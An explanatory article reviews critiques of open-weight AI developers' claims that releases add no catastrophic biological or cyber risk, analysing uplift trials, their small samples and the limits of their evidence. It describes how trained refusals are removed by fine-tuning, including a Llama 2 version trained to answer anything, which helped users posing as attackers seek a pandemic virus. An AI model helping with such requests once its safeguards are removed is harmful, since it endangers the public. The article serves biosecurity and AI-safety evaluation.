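# Outside critiques of open-weight developers' claims that their releases add no catastrophic risk

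## What the developers claimed and how such a claim is built

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are published so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Meta, OpenAI and several younger companies have released such models, usually with some assurance that the release gives attackers no significant new help towards mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. Safety researchers, watchdog groups and biosecurity experts have disputed those assurances, more often questioning the evidence than the conclusion. A model may well be harmless even though its developer's tests could not have shown it.

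### Why a release cannot be recalled

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests and answers, look for suspicious patterns, close accounts, and fix weaknesses once they are found. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these controls, because copies spread to private machines where it can neither see how they are used nor take them back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document for its two gpt-oss models, acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models for harm and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

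Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, and releasing the weights affects some more than others. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they are released with the model, but further training can remove them. For this reason, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the start-up's account of how it decided to publish its Inkling models, does not count refusals as a durable safeguard. A filter on a hosted service is separate software that the developer need not release with the weights. Meta published one such filter, Llama Guard 3, alongside its Llama 3 models, but anyone who runs those models privately can leave it out.

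Defenders of openness accept most of this. In a letter arguing for open weights, Microsoft (2026) conceded that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* grants that developers may be unable to withdraw an open model if its dangerous abilities are discovered only later. Hendrycks, Henderson and colleagues, who are more worried, list irreversible spread among the reasons such models are hard to manage. The disagreement is about testing. A developer that cannot correct a mistake after release depends on the evidence it gathered beforehand, so the quality of that evidence matters more than it would for a hosted model.

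### Uplift, marginal risk and elicitation

Uplift is how much using the model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with a stated alternative such as using the internet alone. In a trial, it is the success rate of people with the model minus that of people with the alternative. The result is hard to interpret without knowing what the alternative was.

Marginal risk is the same subtraction applied to a whole release. It is the risk that the release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a policy paper from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, proposed a framework for estimating it. An analyst has to name the threat, account for existing defences, work out what the model itself contributes, and state the remaining uncertainty. The Stanford group applied the framework to seven kinds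 of misuse, including biological and cyber misuse, and found that existing studies rarely assessed marginal risk rigorously. Critics now make much the same complaint about the developers' own studies.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or training, and it can change a score substantially. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a small example from a ten-problem test of computer-based biological design. The company's model Beam succeeded in 82.1% of completed attempts, but it solved all ten problems at least once when it had three tries at each. The second result is the relevant one for an attacker who can simply try again.

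### The claims in date order

Meta made the best-known early claim in July 2024, with Llama 3.1. It ran a trial comparing people who had the model with people who had only the web, and assessed a "low risk" that release would increase what it called ecosystem risk from biological or chemical attacks. Meta also reported no significant uplift in its cyber tests on the same model family.

Meta was much less specific about Llama 4 in April 2025. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policy documents, preserves a passage of the model card in which Meta names weapons and cyberattacks among its "critical risk areas" and describes its efforts, which included working with experts and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what companies disclose, notes minimal detail and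 no quantitative results for Meta.

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The company separately considered two questions that others have tended to conflate: whether attackers could train the larger model up to the "High" level of its internal risk framework, and whether the release would advance what open models in general can do in biology. It answered no to both.

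Such claims became more common in 2026. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other downloadable models and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add material risk. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published on 15 October, Meta addressed severe risks in one sentence, referred readers to the model card for detailed results, and promised a full evaluation report soon. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection AI, an American start-up, released the weights of Beam a day later. According to FutureSearch, early access began on 5 October, and the model was then released for download on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use and modification. In Beam's technical report, Reflection AI rated the model's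 risk as "Limited" in all four categories it assessed, a rating it defines by comparison with similar open-weight models.

Some developers offer no comparable assurance. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the company had published no safety framework for the model. In such cases, critics have no argument to examine and can only test the model themselves.

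| Date | Developer and model | Wording | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Meta, Llama 3.1 | "low risk" that release will increase ecosystem risk | People with the web alone |
| April 2025 | Meta, Llama 4, in the text kept by ConductAtlas | "We spend additional focus on the following critical risk areas" | None given |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, first finding | "did not reach High capability in Biological and Chemical Risk or Cyber risk" | OpenAI's own threshold |
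| August 2025 | OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, second finding | On whether release would "significantly advance the frontier of biological capabilities": "the answer is no" | Existing open models |
| June 2026 | Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | No safety framework, as The Next Web reported | None given |
| 2026 | Thinking Machines, Inkling | "not likely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose" | Existing open models |
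| October 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark Open | "it met the thresholds our framework requires for release" | Meta's own threshold |
| October 2026 | Reflection AI, Beam | "no material expansion of the threat landscape relative to comparable open-weight models" | Existing open models |

### Three statements that are easy to confuse

The table contains three claims: that a model gives no uplift over the internet, that it gives no uplift over existing open models, and that it falls below its developer's capability threshold. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger protection or should not be released. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, lists these thresholds among the policies' common components.

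Suppose that 5 in 100 novices complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, 20 in 100 with the best open model already available, and 21 in 100 with a new model. Suppose also that the developer's threshold is 30 in 100. The developer can truthfully report that the new model adds almost nothing to what open models already offer and that it falls below the threshold. But the model raises the success rate by 16 percentage points over the internet alone, so a reader would be wrong to take either statement to mean that it is no more useful to an attacker than a search engine.

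Beam is a real example of the same gap. Reflection AI ran four tests of biological knowledge, and Beam scored between 15.5 and 30.9 points above the human-expert reference on each. It ranked first of 13 models on the human pathogen test, at 61%. The company nevertheless rated the biological risk as "Limited", because other open models score about the same (the runner-up on the pathogen test reached 60.7%). This is consistent with the company's definition of the rating. Readers can use the rating to compare Beam with its rivals, but can learn very little from it about how dangerous those rivals are.

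In the same report, Reflection AI also goes from comparing two models to concluding that neither offers novices material uplift. In its trial with human participants, one group used Beam and the other used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Most participants in both groups scored zero, which lends the conclusion some support, but no group worked with the internet alone, so the trial did not measure uplift over the internet.

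Developers have a serious reason to prefer comparing a new model with other open models. An attacker who can already download an equally capable model gains little from the release of one more. Thinking Machines argues similarly that defenders already face models at or above Inkling's level. Unlike developers who make shorter claims, it adds that not advancing the frontier of dangerous ability is "important but not sufficient", because a model that is easier to use or customise can spread an existing ability to more people.

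The comparison is weak because its standard shifts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes static baselines, which fix acceptable risk at a point in time, from marginal ones, which count only the risk a model adds. A marginal baseline rises with every capable release, including those from companies that did no testing. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects to release judgements that rest on "a moving target", depend on internal frameworks and have no external oversight. It notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released similarly capable models without comparable evaluations.

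One problem with a threshold is that the company that sets it also decides whether the model has reached it. A threshold can also depend on competitors' models. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* has the company begin by choosing comparable models as a reference class, so a statement about Meta's thresholds may already include a comparison with rivals.

### From a test result to the world

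An assurance of low risk, however it is worded, depends on four steps. The developer tests a model, infers from the result what that model can do, infers from that what any version others can make will be able to do, and then infers what the release will change in the world. Sound steps cannot make up for a weak one, and critics attack different steps.

Some objections concern the test result itself. A developer may publish no figures, as with Llama 4, leaving outsiders nothing to assess. Or its trial may have included too few people to have much statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. "No significant uplift" can then be the likely outcome whether or not the model helps.

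A second group of critics accepts the figures but questions what they reveal about the tested model. These critics usually object to how the model's abilities were elicited, saying that it had poor tools, had few attempts, or refused questions it could have answered. Reflection AI concedes part of this about its cyber tests. It ran Beam with general-purpose software not tuned for security work and acknowledges that better software could raise the score materially, but it judges that Beam would still fall too far short of a fully autonomous attacker to change its rating. Biosecurity researchers also object that written questions may be a poor measure of the practical help a model can give. Outsiders often cannot settle such points from the published reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that detailed lists of elicitation conditions were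 underdeveloped in every report it examined.

Only claims about open-weight models require an inference from the developer's tests to other people's versions. Testing the model as shipped reveals little about a copy whose refusals somebody has removed, or about a derivative model, made by modifying, merging or further training the original. Developers answer with adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers train the model further to imitate an attacker who wants it to be as dangerous as possible. Developers use the term for different tests. Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, which shows what the model can do once it stops refusing. OpenAI said it aimed to find out whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to a higher level of ability, a question that is harder to answer and more useful for a release decision. Critics of this inference ask whether the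 testers tried as hard as a capable attacker would, and whether any test before release can anticipate years of modification by strangers.

The last inference, about the release's effect on the world, depends least on testing. For biological and chemical weapons, Reflection AI also considers real-world barriers outside the model, and for cyberattacks it counts the benefit of open release to defenders. These considerations may be right, but no score in the report establishes them. Critics reply that a model may lower some of those barriers, that attackers can adapt faster than defenders, and that many small increases in risk may add up to a large one.

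### Who the critics are

Zach Stein-Perlman, whose website AI Lab Watch tracks what AI companies do about extreme risks, argues that companies often don't explain in their reports why their test results support their conclusions about what a model can do. METR, a research non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, works on how companies test and report. Two of its staff co-wrote a reporting standard called STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from SecureBio and the Centre for the Governance of AI, consulting 23 experts, some from AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, grades companies on what they disclose, so it mainly criticises missing test results.

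SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk management, has tested GLM-5.2 itself. Its representative Henry Papadatos disputes the inference about real-world effects. He argues that attackers move faster than defenders and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, criticized the thresholds. It welcomed Meta's admission in its 2025 framework that some models may be too dangerous to release, but complained of omissions and ambiguities, including an exclusive focus on misuse.

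Biosecurity researchers at RAND, an American research institute, question the assumption that novices can't use a model's advice without hands-on laboratory skill. Those at SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent engineered pandemics, build tests of models' biological knowledge and refusals. Reflection AI used several of these tests for Beam, so the developer and its potential critics share the same measurements and can disagree only about what the results imply.

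## Trials with people: what small samples can show

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial with people. Meta and Reflection AI each ran one before publishing weights, and each used the result to argue that its release was safe. Their conclusions may be correct, but small trials often miss real effects, so the strength of this evidence depends on how large an effect had to be for these two trials to detect it.

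### Meta's two trials of Llama 3

Meta described its chemical and biological trial in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on the model family. Teams of two people had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Low-skill teams had no formal training, while moderate-skill teams had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams used only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3, which Meta had set up to search the web, run code, and retrieve passages from hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

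Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each plan at four stages of the attack, on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. They used a Delphi process, comparing their judgements over several rounds, to reduce individual bias. Meta then combined the scores into one figure per plan. It found no significant uplift overall, for either size of model, or for either the chemical or the biological scenarios.

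Much of this design is sound. The tools probably brought out more of Llama 3's ability than a plain chat window would have. Meta also included people with some training, whom most later trials left out.

The published result is much harder to assess because Meta does not report the number of teams, their average scores or how large an uplift the data could rule out. Meta mentions a power analysis from a preliminary study, which it says ensured that the sample was "sufficient for statistical analysis". A power analysis calculates how many teams a trial needs to detect an effect of a chosen size with a chosen probability, but Meta disclosed neither the size nor the probability. The same sample could be large enough to detect a doubling of scores but far too small to detect a 20% rise.

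Working in pairs also reduces statistical power, because each pair writes one plan and so provides only one observation. A trial with 40 people in pairs has a sample of 20. The separate comparisons have even less power because each uses only part of the data, so their failure to reach significance adds little to the overall finding.

Meta was more open about its cyber trial, which Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) describe in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. The 62 volunteers were Meta employees. Half were specialists in offensive security, who attack systems to test them, and half had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on a simulated hacking challenge with ordinary internet search, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with both search and Llama 3 405B. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed and timed each phase.

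Novices completed 22% more phases with the model and took about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither group's change was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge even with the model's help.

Every volunteer used the model in the second hour, which makes these figures difficult to interpret. Practice in the first hour could have inflated the model's apparent benefit. But some volunteers may have had less time in the second hour because of meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model while it was writing, which could have hidden a benefit. Giving half of the volunteers the model first would have dealt with the practice problem. Wan and colleagues list these weaknesses and acknowledge that "only large effect sizes can be detected".

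Meta's researchers nevertheless call the uplift "negligible", which fits the experts' results better than the novices' 22% rise. Meta's main report changed the wording to "insignificant uplift", which in everyday English means a trivial benefit but in statistics means a benefit, possibly a large one, that the trial could not distinguish from chance.

### Reflection AI's trial of Beam

Reflection AI recruited 20 participants through an outside provider. All had studied subjects outside science and technology, to undergraduate level or below. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Each person had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, using only the assigned model. The trial involved no laboratory work.

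The firm Nemesys Insights and two outside specialists drew up a weighted list of 14 things that a workable plan should contain. The list determined 80% of each plan's score, and the other 20% depended on how far through the sequence of stages the plan succeeded. One expert marked all the plans.

Eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. The average scores were 6.6 for Kimi and 0.4 for Beam, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average falls to roughly 1.1.

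Reflection AI acknowledges most of the trial's limitations. It says that the estimates are uncertain, one submission can shift a group's average substantially, the trial covered a single pathogen and the result is not statistically significant. It also describes the trial as one piece of evidence among several. But it writes that, given the small sample and the outlier, it can only conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A small sample and an outlier are reasons for a weaker conclusion. The results show that most of these novices made no progress in five hours with either model, but without an internet-only group for comparison, the trial cannot show what the models added.

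The participant who scored 56 had no scientific education and worked for an afternoon with a model that anyone can download, yet an expert marked the resulting plan far above all the others. That person may have been unusually able or have already known something useful, or the marker may have been generous. When anyone can obtain a model, the frequency of rare successes matters more than the average, and small trials are particularly bad at measuring it. A trial of ten people cannot establish whether such a result would occur once in 400 novices or almost once in two.

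The many zeros also create what statisticians call a floor effect. If a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, a moderately helpful model and a useless one will produce the same scores. Reflection AI could have learned more from a longer trial, or from a marking scheme that gave credit for early progress.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A significance test assumes that the model makes no difference and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. This frequency is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. A high p-value means that chance could explain the gap, but in a small trial chance could explain almost any gap, even one that the model caused.

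A 95% confidence interval is a range of values that fit the data, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 trials. Two of the ten Kimi users (20%) scored above zero, which gives an interval from about 3% to 56%. For Beam, one success in ten gives an interval from about 0.3% to 45%. So Kimi K3 might get nearly half of all novices above zero and Beam almost none, or the reverse.

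The number of people needed in each group depends on the two success rates, p₁ and p₂, that the researchers want to tell apart:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For success rates of 10% and 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 196, so telling them apart takes about 200 people in each group. With ten in each group, the standard test for small counts would detect the same doubling only about once in a hundred trials. Even if nobody in one group succeeded, five of the ten in the other would have to succeed for the difference to be significant.

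When experts score each plan, statisticians measure the model's effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people in the same group usually differ. A trial with ten people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.3 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. An effect that large would put the average person with the model above roughly 90% of the people without it. A model could help attackers considerably and still have a much smaller effect than that.

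Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe an early RAND trial of biological attack planning. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to work with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no significant difference in the viability of their plans (p = 0.64). The language models tested dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

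OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published in 2024, had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI gave 25 people in each group access to the model and compared them with the other 25. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, those with the model scored higher on average, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant. The larger gain among the biologists may also be due to chance, but it is a reason to be careful about relying only on trials with novices.

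The table shows the same reasoning applied to the four trials in which plans were scored. The RAND figure is based on an assumed even split of the teams between two conditions, which is the most favourable case.

| Trial | Size of groups | Smallest effect it would detect with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2023 models | 15 teams in total | About 1.6 standard deviations |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 25 against 25 | About 0.8 standard deviations |
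| Meta, Llama 3 | Number of teams not given | Impossible to calculate |
| Reflection AI, Beam | 10 against 10 | About 1.3 standard deviations |

The trials could have ruled out only large effects, or in Meta's case effects of an unknown size, and the developers' summaries did not make that clear. This does not show that the developers were wrong, and Llama 3 may well have added little to a web search in 2024.

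### What a test for equivalence would need

A developer that wants to show the absence of material uplift can use a different kind of test. In an equivalence trial, the researchers decide in advance on a margin, the largest difference that they would regard as unimportant. They can claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. For a safety claim only the upper end matters, since nobody would object to a model that made attackers less successful. (Medical researchers call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test.)

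A developer that recruits fewer people is more likely to be able to report "no significant uplift" under an ordinary significance test. Under an equivalence test, a small trial will have a wide confidence interval and will usually fail to show equivalence, so a developer that wants a reassuring result has to pay for a large trial.

The required sample size depends heavily on the margin of uplift researchers want to rule out. If 10% of novices complete a task with or without the model, researchers would need about 110 people in each group to show that the uplift is below 10 percentage points, with 80% power and a 5% risk of false reassurance. For a margin of 5 points they would need about 445 in each group, because halving the margin quadruples the sample.

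Choosing the margin requires a judgement about risk that cannot be derived from statistics. One additional success among twenty novices would be a small effect in a study of teaching methods, but it would be alarming if the task were a large part of making a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Developers rely on words such as "material" and "significant" in their release statements without saying what margin they mean.

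Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, came closer to a proper definition than Meta or Reflection AI did. They had 527 participants write attack plans across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Some used public tools alone, some had a pre-release Amazon model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model one day and revised it with the model the next. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model marked each plan four to six times.

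The researchers decided beforehand to call an uplift material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the marking scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the radiological domain met this standard. After Amazon trained the model further and updated its moderation system, results in follow-up tests no longer exceeded the threshold. A developer that publishes weights could use the further training but could not rely on the moderation.

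The study's negative finding for biology is more informative than Reflection AI's. It rests on 49 people who had the model from the start and 90 who planned without it, enough to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation before correction for multiple comparisons. It still does not demonstrate equivalence, because failing to meet the study's conditions for a material uplift does not show that the uplift was below a tenth of the scale. Each of those conditions made a finding of material uplift less likely.

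Nemesys Insights was involved in both studies, but Amazon's had at least 120 participants in every domain, while Reflection AI's had 20 in all. Reflection AI is a start-up and Amazon is one of the world's largest companies, which may explain the difference, but the smaller trial still has less statistical power.

### Novices in the laboratory

Experts can give a plan a high score even if its author could never carry it out. Two recent studies therefore gave novices access to real laboratories. Both used harmless materials and compared novices who had only the internet with novices who also had AI models.

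*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. They had about three days to make common bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used only the internet, and the other five also used OpenAI's o1 model.

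On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed the task, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The difference is 40 percentage points, but the standard test gives a p-value of about 0.5. On a second attempt, one more person in each group succeeded, bringing the o1 group to four out of five. (The published total for the control group is three out of five, although the researchers' description implies two.) Staff helped people who got stuck, so the success rates probably overstate what participants could have done alone.

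Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people and laboratories vary too much for formal hypothesis tests to be useful in this kind of study, a conclusion that is awkward for both developers and critics. They think researchers should concentrate on how a model helps and where people fail. For example, they observed that an earlier version of ChatGPT, which could process images and sound, repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The final setup with o1 seemed to solve this problem, though some users found its answers so long that they slowed the work down.

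Observations like these can help a developer decide which abilities to watch, but they cannot support a claim that uplift is small. A developer that adopted this approach would have to stop citing the lack of a statistically significant effect as evidence of safety.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, with 153 participants. The team recruited people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most of the team came from the research organisation Active Site, and one member was a METR researcher. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

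Participants attempted five tasks that represent much of the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers publicly registered their main measure, completion of the three central tasks.

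Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks, and so did four in the AI group (5.2%). This is the best evidence yet for the view that the need for practical skill protects against untrained attackers. Participants had eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory, and access to several of the strongest models of the time did not visibly raise the number who finished. Real attackers would also have had to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, steps the trial left out. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any individual model.

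The same trial also supports the critics. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given how few people succeeded, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. At the internet group's success rate, a trial would need more than 300 people per group for 80% power to detect a doubling.

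The researchers planned the trial to have adequate statistical power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the same groups. Both sets of figures were much too high, so the trial was underpowered. A power analysis is only as reliable as such guesses, which is another reason to want the details of Meta's. Meta may have been sincere in saying that its sample was sufficient and still have relied on assumptions that its trial disproved.

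The intermediate results also favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions (79.7% against 62.5%), but because the researchers compared several tasks, one such result could be a coincidence. The AI group also grew the cells about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four main tasks.

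After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer can point out that the data probably rule out more than a 2.6-fold increase, and a critic can reply that the most likely value is still a modest benefit, which readers would not guess from "no significant difference" alone.

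### Novices at the computer

The results look very different for work done on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several leading models. Another 47 people with technical training worked on the longer problems, mostly one each.

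Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the increase.

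On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with the models and 10.4% without them, while experts using the internet scored 31%. Novices with the models also outscored the experts on a virology test (27.7% to 22.2%), but the experts did better in molecular biology (32.5% to 25.3%). Reflection AI later used the same SecureBio tests to measure Beam.

This study contradicts any general claim that AI models give novices nothing beyond what they can find online. However, only ten people answered the written questions. They knew when they were using AI, and a few found some of the questions posted on the internet. The large number of answers makes the estimate precise for these participants and problems, but it does not make ten people representative of the population. The tasks were also all done on a computer, and Zhang and colleagues describe the effect on laboratory work as an open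 question.

One of the eight problem sets offers some support to developers. In a long virology exercise, novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%, a difference the researchers treat as negligible. Every participant had received the key scientific paper. Models may therefore help mostly by finding and selecting sources, and so add less for someone who already knows what to read. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

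A more worrying finding for developers is that the models often did better alone than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. In both studies, the way people used the models partly limited their results, and people can learn to use them better. An open-weight model remains available while its users improve, so its uplift may grow after release even if nobody changes the weights. A trial before release measures only what people could do with the model at that time.

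The two larger studies are compatible. Novices with AI gave much better answers to hard questions, but they were not clearly better at finishing a long series of practical tasks. These results are more reassuring about untrained people working alone than about people who have laboratory skills but lack specialist knowledge, a group neither study recruited.

### Replies to the small-sample criticism

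Some who do not oppose open release also make this criticism. Zhang and colleagues complain of "extremely small sample sizes" in earlier work, and RAND has listed statistical power among the main difficulties of trials with people. Developers do have several reasonable answers to it.

Large trials are expensive and slow, which is a good reason to run a small one but doesn't change what the small one shows. Participants in the Active Site trial spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and the results appeared six months after the last session, when the companies had already released newer models. A small company could not repeat this for every release. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, which would address one of the gaps in its Beam study.

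Small trials can also detect very large effects. If most of the Beam users had produced workable plans and none of the Kimi users had, 20 people would have been enough to show the difference. Reflection AI could accurately have said that it found no sign of a dramatic advantage over Kimi K3. That claim would have been useful, but much weaker than the one the company made.

Reflection AI presents the Beam trial as only one input, to be read with test scores and expert opinion. This is sensible as long as the other evidence supports the same conclusion, but Beam's high scores for biological knowledge did not. The trial was the evidence that might have shown that novices could not turn this knowledge into a workable plan, so its weakness matters more than it would if the test scores had been low.

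Combining small trials requires the figures from each, and Meta did not publish them for its chemical and biological trial. The published results also do not all centre on zero, which weakens any argument developers could make that many small trials with the same result amount to a large one. Novices in Meta's cyber trial completed more phases with the model, OpenAI's participants wrote more accurate answers, and the Los Alamos volunteers succeeded more often on their first attempt. Other results showed worse performance with the model, including those of Meta's security experts and the main measure in the Active Site trial. The trials tested different models on different tasks, so a simple average would mean little, but recording every non-significant result as "no uplift" would discard most of the information collected.

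## Biosecurity experts who questioned the models themselves

Biosecurity researchers have also examined models by asking them for dangerous help and judging the answers. This is much quicker than a laboratory study, and a specialist may notice abilities that a standard test would miss. But these exercises usually have no comparison group, so even an alarming answer does not show whether an attacker could have done as well without the model.

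### The 2023 exercise with Llama 2

The best-known exercise on an open-weight model took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) describe asking 17 people to find out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Some knew no biology, while others were graduate students in synthetic biology, though not in virology. The researchers, several of them from SecureBio, chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to it, so it would probably fail to spread today.

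Participants questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B, then the largest model with public weights. One was the ordinary chat version, which was trained to refuse some requests. An outside developer had trained the other, nicknamed "Spicy", to answer anything, and the researchers had trained it further on published virology papers.

The researchers told participants, who were posing as would-be murderers, to state their purpose openly. A real attacker would lie, but the team wanted to imitate a future model with reliable safeguards. Llama 2's safeguards are imperfect, but it usually refuses requests that blunt, so the ordinary version could represent a well-protected model, and Spicy could represent the same model with its protection removed. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely. The ordinary version almost always refused them, while Spicy nearly always tried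 to help, often after a remark about ethics or the law.

The researchers judged success by privately mapping several routes to the virus, listing the key information each required, and checking the chat logs against that list. After one to three hours, no participant had everything needed for any route, though one came very close. The researchers then asked Spicy about whatever participants had missed and found that it could supply every answer. In their own tests, Spicy could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes.

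That last condition is demanding. Participants wasted considerable time on facts and citations that the models had invented, and spotting an invented fact in virology takes more than a novice's knowledge. The researchers also knew what to ask, because they had written the checklist. The participants' failure to finish is better evidence of what the model could do for non-experts than the researchers' follow-up questions, which show what it could produce for an expert.

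Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the capabilities needed to acquire pandemic agents. The exercise supports their claim about safeguards well, since removing Llama 2's refusals cost about $200, against an estimated $3 million to $6 million in computing to train such a model from scratch. Their forecast about what future models will be able to do needs other evidence, because Llama 2 did not help anyone complete a route to acquiring such an agent.

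### Objections and replies

The design's most serious gap was that it had no group using only the internet. Participants could search the web while they questioned the models, so nobody can tell how much of their progress came from Llama 2. Jeff Kaufman, who worked at SecureBio with some of the paper's authors, raised this within days in *Public Weights?* (2023). He thought the paper showed convincingly that publishing weights lets others remove safeguards, but that it left open whether current models already helped people to cause a pandemic. He asked for a follow-up that included a group with no language model, and guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse. The probability of that result on a prediction market was only 17%.

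Members of the team accepted much of the criticism. They had considered including a group with only internet access but decided against it, and they agreed that the exercise did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. They revised the paper to emphasize future models more. Critics replied that the experiment then had little bearing on the conclusion, because a forecast depends on how models will improve and what attackers lack, and a few hours with Llama 2 could not establish either. One author answered that a demonstration with non-experts makes the danger clearer to policymakers than an expert's word would.

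This is a reasonable motive for a demonstration, but it also helps explain why some critics called the work advocacy. The paper proposes that developers who release weights should be liable for any catastrophe their models contribute to, whoever causes it, and should have to insure against it. Premiums would rise with a model's biological abilities. Critics expected such a rule to amount to a ban on open models, and noted that the paper's funder, Open Philanthropy, also supported several of the groups calling for restrictions.

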